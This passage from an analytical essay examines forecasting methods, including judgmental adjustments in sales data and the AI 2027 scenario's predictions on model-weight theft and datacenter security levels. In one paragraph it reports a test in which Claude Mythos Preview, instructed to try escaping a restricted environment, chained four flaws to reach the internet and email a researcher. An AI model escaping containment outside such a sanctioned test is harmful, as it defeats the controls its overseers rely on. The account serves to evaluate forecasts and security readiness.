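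The same survey shows how much the apparent size of a shift depends on how it is measured. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. This is a fivefold increase, or a rise of four percentage points. A forecaster applying this shift to a 41.5% poll answer could add four points and get 45.5%, or multiply by five and get an impossible 207.5%. Multiplying the odds by the same factor as in the survey gives 79%. The survey gives no reason to prefer one of these methods over another.

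### Deriving outcomes from assumptions with a model

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper for the Anthropic Institute (part of the AI company Anthropic), Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use a model to calculate economic results in three scenarios, rather than asking people how AI will affect growth. For each scenario, they choose values for what AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it helps. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say these aren't predictions.

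The core of the calculation is simple. To a first approximation, the rise in productivity is labor's share of income, multiplied by the share of tasks done with AI and the gain on each of those tasks. In the "substantial" scenario, AI affects 30% of the economy's tasks in 2030, people use it for 40% of those, and the gain is 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or about 57%:

0.6 × (0.3 × 0.4) × 0.45 ≈ 3.2%

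The full model gives 3.1%. GDP rises by more than that, mainly because higher returns attract investment.

Korinek and colleagues then surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers or assist them, and how long displaced workers would need to find another job. They turned each person's answers into settings for the model:

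| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Median from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% | 44% |
| Share of those for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% | +8.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

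The public's answers are thus close to the substantial scenario, but nobody in this survey forecast GDP, so the answers are not a prediction of 5.3% growth. If the extra 8.6% builds up over five years on top of the model's normal 2% growth, total growth is about 3.7% a year. The members of the public whom Karger and colleagues asked directly expected 2.4% for 2025–2029. The surveys had different respondents and took place months apart, which may explain some of the difference, but people may also not connect what they expect of AI with what they expect of the economy.

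The result depends heavily on how the researchers measured AI's ability. Based on their answers about the eight tasks, respondents in cognitive occupations expected AI to be able to do 71% of knowledge work by 2030. When asked about their own jobs, they put the share at 27% of their hours. If the model used 27%, AI would affect about 17% of the economy's tasks, less than in the modest scenario.

The extreme scenario also helps to explain the economists' caution. Its GDP figure implies average growth of about 8% a year over five years, while the economists expected 3.3% under rapid progress. Much of the difference probably comes from adoption, which Korinek and colleagues set at 60% and the economists had to judge for themselves. AI's abilities don't explain the difference, because the rapid scenario includes capable robots and the extreme one leaves out advances in robotics.

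Unlike an adjustment by hand, a model like this lets a reader who doubts the 60% change it and see what happens to growth. A similar model for SL5 would need to include how long secure facilities take to build, how much of that work AI could speed up, and how much AI would help attackers. There is far less data on these than on productivity, so experts would still have to supply most of the numbers. But they would answer narrower questions, and the scenario's author would no longer choose the size of the final adjustment.

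### How respondents interpret the condition

Respondents can accept the same scenario and still imagine different worlds. Karger and colleagues described AI's abilities in research, writing, programming and robotics in each scenario. In the written explanations, they found that respondents who departed from these descriptions most often assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. They think this had a limited effect, but some of the disagreement they attribute to economics may be about what "rapid" means. Respondents could also differ on whether AI would barely reach the rapid scenario or go far beyond it.

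Differences in what respondents imagine could easily reverse the answer to a security question. A respondent told to assume "fast AI progress" might imagine that OpenBrain alone has the best hacking AI, or that thieves have it too. A pollster can specify who has it and how closely the government already works with the company. Each added detail makes the question clearer but the scenario less likely, and brings the pollster closer to telling respondents the plot.

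The condition can then persuade respondents as well as inform them, as stories did in the psychological experiments. A description of AI that writes prizewinning books and finishes years of research in days gives respondents many reasons to expect large effects. The survey may also have biased forecasts in the opposite direction. Karger and colleagues suspect that respondents stayed too close to the historical data displayed prominently next to the questions. The survey asked every respondent for forecasts under all three scenarios, so the results can't show which influence was stronger. A pollster could test this by giving each scenario to a different random group, but this would take more respondents and wouldn't show how far each person's forecast moves between scenarios.

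The choice of scenarios may also affect the probabilities respondents give them. Bouchard objected that even LEAP's slow scenario assumed a lot of progress and that the survey offered no option for stagnation, which could lead respondents to expect more from AI than they otherwise would. The report's author answered that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. Neither had a second version of the question to compare, so the size of any effect is unknown.

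Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. At most one of the three scenarios will turn out to be the best match, so the forecasts for the other two can't be checked. The economists' average estimate implies an 86% chance that their forecasts for rapid progress will be uncheckable.

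## Adjusted forecasts compared with outcomes

Companies adjust sales forecasts by hand every week or month and soon learn how much they sold. No comparable record exists for scenarios, so sales forecasts offer the best evidence on what happens when people override a number because they think they know something it leaves out.

### Sales forecasts in four companies

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, studied more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a pharmaceutical company, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. Software first extrapolated each product's past sales. Forecasters then met colleagues from departments such as marketing and production, and adjusted the forecast if they expected something the software could not account for, such as a promotion or a price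 change. On average, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate at the three manufacturers but not at the retailer.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, reports that the three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The retailer changed 14% in one product group and 8% in another, and it supplied so much of the data that the share for the whole sample was only 19%. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports 75% for the same four companies. That is close to the average for the manufacturers and can't be the share of all 60,000 forecasts.

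The table shows the gap between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales. The averages leave out the most extreme 2%.

| Forecasts | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
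| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Lowering a forecast usually made it more accurate. When the manufacturers raised one, the median error fell slightly but the average error rose by about 10 points, because a minority of the increases made forecasts much worse. Over all the forecasts the manufacturers changed, the average error fell by 3.6 points. If they had kept their reductions and dropped every increase, it would have fallen by about 9 points. Fildes and Goodwin give that figure as over 20 points, but this seems to be the improvement on the lowered forecasts alone.

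Percentage errors make upward adjustments to forecasts look worse than they are. If a planner raises a forecast from 100 units to 150 and sales turn out to be 50, the error rises from 100% to 200%. If sales turn out to be 200, it falls from 50% to 25%. The adjustment is 50 units in both cases, but the percentage error rises four times as much as it falls. In similar company data, measured without this distortion, upward adjustments did little good on average, cutting the error by about 4%, while downward adjustments cut it by 29%.

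Even the direction was often wrong. About 34% of the manufacturers' increases should have been reductions or no change, and 28% of the reductions should have gone the other way. Larger changes were more likely to be right. Among the increases, 55% of the smaller half went in the right direction, compared with 74% of the larger half. Fildes and Goodwin think that people make large changes only when they have reliable information, because doing so takes courage, while small changes are often tweaks to show that the forecaster is still doing a job.

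When Fildes and colleagues tested the effect of skipping the smaller half of forecasters' changes, accuracy did not improve, because most of the lost accuracy came from large increases that overshot or went the wrong way. Halving every change worked better for increases. In data held back for testing, it cut the manufacturers' average error from 42.5% to 38.1%, though the unadjusted software forecasts had an error of only 32.3%.

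### Reasons for raising a forecast

The forecasters usually believed they had good reasons for their changes, and often they did. But Fildes and Goodwin found that the forecasters also came up with explanations for random swings in sales. Fildes and Goodwin retell Nassim Taleb's story about the day in December 2003 when news broke of Saddam Hussein's capture. The price of US Treasury bonds rose, then fell half an hour later, and Bloomberg News gave the capture as the reason for both.

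Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism for most of the bad increases. Forecasters who estimate the effect of a promotion hear about it from sales and marketing colleagues who want it to succeed. After a change in the wrong direction, 43% of the manufacturers' next increases were wrong too, so the data don't support the simpler explanation that the extra sales arrived a month late.

The companies also had little chance to learn which reasons were good. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said their company recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies did so effectively. Dean did better, because the security forecast gives a reason for each increase.

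The retailer's results were poor for a different reason. Its staff often raised a forecast to the amount of stock that would cover all but the most extreme demand, and still called it a forecast. If someone expects to sell 500 units but writes down 550 for that reason, the number will score badly against actual sales and may mislead colleagues, even though the person made no error of judgment. Readers of AI 2027 can be misled in a similar way if they treat a number that assumes the story's events as a forecast for the real world.

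### Later studies

Newer data mostly confirm the difference between increases and reductions. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Increases were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while reductions usually helped, especially large ones. The paper found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information that the software lacked. They seemed instead to react to irrelevant or less informative cues.

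People can also confuse a forecast with a goal even when they know exactly what to predict. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, gave a forecasting task to 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters. Participants who knew that the company had a high target for keeping products in stock tended to forecast too much demand, especially during promotions. The earlier studies they review had conflicting results on promotions. Trapero and colleagues (2013) found that managers' adjustments for promotions were often too large, but De Baets and Harvey (2020) found that promotion forecasts tended to be too low.

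Accuracy isn't always the right test of an adjustment. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment in which a chain of spare-parts stores let its merchants override the forecasts that its ordering software used. Profits were 4.92% higher on average than with the software alone. The experiment also confirmed that better forecasts don't necessarily bring higher profits. A scenario may likewise be useful for planning even if its numbers are off, but that usefulness isn't evidence that the numbers are right.

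### From sales forecasts to a scenario

The main lesson for a scenario author is that a plausible reason for raising a forecast is weak evidence that raising it will improve it. Most of the harmful increases in the four companies probably had plausible reasons too. An increase is more likely to improve the forecast if the reason is a definite fact that the original forecast left out.

The comparison with AI 2027 has limits. The companies' software didn't account for promotions, so staff who knew about one could add useful information. Dean was adjusting the answers of people who may already have considered fast AI progress, which would leave less room for a useful change. But ten people's answers are much less reliable than years of sales data, so overriding them sacrifices less accuracy.

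The source of bias differs too. A sales team wants high sales, so its errors tend to be upward. Dean had no obvious reason to want datacenters to be secure, but the plot depended on the government discovering the theft. Any bias would therefore be toward numbers that fit the plot, whether higher or lower than the poll's.

If Dean raised the chance of SL5 before 2028 from the polled 41.5% to 50%, a planner who applied the halving rule would keep half of that increase and get about 46%. At 46%, the more likely outcome is again that the cluster misses the deadline. Nobody has tested the rule on forecasts of this kind. It worked in the companies because people made the same kind of mistake thousands of times.

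### The pace of AI progress since AI 2027

Dean's stated reasons for raising the numbers were that AI capabilities advance quickly in the story and that the government gets involved early. Both developments can be compared with events so far.

In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the story's predictions for 2025. They estimated a pace for each measurable prediction, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the story and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, leading companies in the story reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the story came out in April and $500 billion by October. This gain took about six months instead of the two in the story, so the pace was roughly a third of what was predicted.

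| Prediction for 2025 | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June | October |
| Leader's advantage over other top American companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure of 65% depends on how the 15 predictions are combined. Seven of them concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged within each category first, so computing power counted only once, and got between 58% and 66%. They consider computing power less informative than direct measures of what AI can do. Their choice is sensible, and it is easier to trust because it lowers their own score.

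The result for the length of tasks that AI can complete also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress on METR's time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as a central version of the team's April 2025 model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the team had originally published, which contained an error. Most of the story's descriptive predictions came true, but many of these were easy. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that some of the passages they graded were already true when they published the story.

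The team's later estimate of 70–90% is based on a different list of predictions. The new list leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, so one of the largest misses, on SWE-bench Verified, no longer counts. We therefore can't use the two figures to measure how much progress sped up between them. METR's time horizon provides separate evidence that progress did speed up. By April 2026 it was doubling about every four months, faster than the five and a half months the forecasters had assumed.

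Fast progress was thus a reasonable assumption, but reasonably fast progress is not enough to meet a security deadline at the end of 2027. The story covers the 33 months after its publication. At 70–90% of the story's pace, the same progress would take 37 to 47 months and finish between spring 2028 and early 2029. If security improved in step with AI, SL5 would arrive after the poll's deadline. The delay could be shorter, because this calculation assumes a steady pace and the team expects AI to speed up its own development.

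### An outside review

*AI 2027 Update* (2026) is by FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff contributed to AI 2027's timelines supplement and gave its most cautious estimates. FutureSearch had expected a superhuman programmer in 2032. In April 2026 it moved its forecast to 2031, after finding that many of AI 2027's predictions looked "scarily close" to events.

Several of the matches are impressive. In the story, an AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of being trained to program and browse the web. Anthropic's security researchers said Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability arose in much the same way. The model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. In one test, researchers told it to try to break out of a restricted environment. It combined four flaws to escape and reach the internet, then emailed one of the researchers.

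FutureSearch did not score the story, because it saw no way to count how many details were right or how close they came. Instead, it listed similarities, some of them loose. For instance, in the story OpenBrain sidelines or fires individual employees who sympathize with AI safety. FutureSearch compared this with the US government's decision to blacklist an entire company, Anthropic, but a reader looking for differences could count it as a miss.

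One of the other matches has since weakened. FutureSearch noted that Anthropic had restricted Mythos to about 40 organizations, much as OpenBrain keeps its best model to itself in the story. But in November 2026, Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that it was making its newest model generally available in a version with stronger safeguards. FutureSearch also noted that China had done little of what the story describes. The AI 2027 team later agreed that China had not merged its AI companies into one national effort, which it does in the story in mid-2026.

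### Government involvement in 2026

The US government has become heavily involved with AI companies, as in the story, but much of this involvement does not support Dean's argument. According to FutureSearch, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop some of its limits on military use of its models, the defense secretary declared it a supply-chain risk, a label normally applied to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to make Anthropic remove its restrictions. In the story, officials instead consider using this law to move other companies' computing power to OpenBrain.

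The dispute is still in court. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that an appeals court sided with the government. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A federal court in California had earlier ruled that a parallel designation under another law was illegal retaliation for the company's speech. In June 2026 the government also suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models.

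The government took far more interest in AI companies after January 2025, but Dean's adjustments depended on a particular kind of interest. Government involvement helps with detection mainly if the company trusts officials enough to report a theft at once. A company that is suing the government may hesitate, or its lawyers may insist on reporting quickly to avoid further trouble. The SL5 adjustment depended on officials helping to protect a datacenter, which none of these measures did.

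The argument works better for OpenAI, which expanded its Pentagon contract and accepted terms that Anthropic had refused. The effect of government involvement may depend on which company the thieves target, but the January question asked only about "frontier" weights from the United States.

### Security levels at the end of 2026

The adjusted forecasts are not due yet. In the story, the theft takes place in February 2027 and WSL5 arrives at the end of that year. The only milestone due now is the leading American company reaching WSL3, which Dean predicted for December 2026 without adjusting a poll.

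WSL3 means a 95% chance of stopping a crime syndicate, an industrial spy or a disgruntled employee from stealing the weights within two months. Dean placed OpenAI and Anthropic at WSL2 in December 2024, assuming that about 1,000 employees at each worked with the weights. Google might already have been at WSL3, according to Dean, so the prediction could come true simply because Google took the lead. The main remaining step was to restrict the fast internet connections out of datacenters, since a thief would need to move a file of about eight terabytes.

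No public independent assessment appears to settle the matter. Later in 2026, the AI 2027 team said they thought Anthropic and OpenAI did not yet deserve the SL3 label, because neither was secure against current AI agents, though they added that the weights alone might be better protected. RAND defined its security levels with human attackers in mind, so it is unclear how to count an AI agent that already works inside the company.

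Even a thorough audit would struggle with the 95% threshold. To be 95% confident that a company stops at least 95% of such attacks, an auditor would have to watch 59 independent attempts all fail:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05

Companies can test their own defenses, but they are unlikely to run 59 realistic operations with budgets of up to $1 million each. Any assessment of the outcome will therefore depend largely on expert judgment, as the original forecast did.

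Dean allows about 12 months to get from WSL3 to WSL5. If the leading company enters 2027 at WSL2, it has to reach WSL3 first. That would be a good reason to lower the chance of WSL5 by the end of 2027, whatever the pace of AI progress.

### Premises, outcomes and luck

An adjustment can make a forecast less accurate even when the assumptions behind it come true. In an example from Fildes and Goodwin, a forecaster raises a sales forecast from 600 units to 650, and the company sells 580. Suppose the forecaster raised it because of a planned promotion, which then went ahead. The forecaster correctly expected the promotion but misjudged its effect. Similarly, rapid AI progress in 2027 would not show that Dean was right about how much that progress improves security.

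Conversely, a company might reach WSL5 in December 2027 because a war scare led the government to take over its datacenters. Dean's date would then be correct, but the reason in the footnote would have contributed little to the outcome.

A single outcome also says very little about a probability. Suppose Dean's adjusted chance of detection was 55%. If a state steals the weights in 2027 and the government finds out within a month, this result was

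0.55 / 0.469 ≈ 1.17

times as likely by Dean's number as by the poll's. A reader who had thought both numbers equally credible should now give Dean's a 54% chance of being the better one. If the government fails to find out in time, the same reader should favor the poll by about as much. Even if 55% were exactly right, it would take about 230 such thefts, on average, before the evidence favored it over 46.9% by 20 to 1.

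The detection forecast may be impossible to score, because it applies only if a state steals the weights in 2027, and the public may never hear of a theft that nobody notices. Thefts that the government discovers are more likely to become known, so the public record will tend to make detection look easier than it is. The government may also discover a theft and keep it secret, in which case outsiders couldn't tell that the forecast was right.

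### Survey medians without adjustment

If poll results were usually far too low, raising them would be a sensible habit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast developments for the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project worked with it on the review. Most respondents were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Nobody adjusted their median answers to fit a story:

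| Measure at the end of 2025 | Level when respondents answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
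| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The first and fifth medians were almost exactly right. Forecasters expected too little progress in hacking and computer use, and too much in programming. They were furthest off on revenue, which was nearly twice their forecast, and on public concern, which was less than a third of their forecast.

Raising all seven medians by a tenth because AI was advancing quickly would have improved three of them (hacking, computer use and revenue) and made four worse. One of the four was public concern, which depends on how people respond to AI rather than on what it can do. Whether the government discovers a theft also depends partly on how people and institutions respond, so fast AI progress is a less reliable guide to it than to a benchmark score.

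The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. A common way to score such forecasts is to average the squared gaps between the probabilities and the outcomes, counting an event that happens as 1:

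(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

Lower scores are better, so answering 50% every time would have done slightly better, with a score of 0.25. If OpenAI had not changed the weapons rating, the score would have been 0.12, a good record.

The revenue question shows what a justified increase looks like. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the companies were actually earning about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, and applying this to the later figure gives

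6.4 × 16 / 4.7 ≈ $21.8 billion

This is still too low, but much closer to $30.4 billion. Epoch AI made this correction in hindsight, but anyone who had known the newer figure at the time could have made it without any view about the future of AI.

Dean also beat the survey on one of its questions. In the security forecast, Dean predicted that the best AI would score 80% on Cybench in December 2025. The actual score was 82%, and the survey's median forecast was 62%. The comparison somewhat favors Dean, who wrote later and allowed the AI ten attempts at each problem. Still, Dean had fitted a curve to earlier scores, and Epoch AI suspects that many respondents went wrong because they did not extrapolate the trend. Dean had no such trend to extrapolate for the detection of stolen weights and had to rely on an argument about how governments behave.
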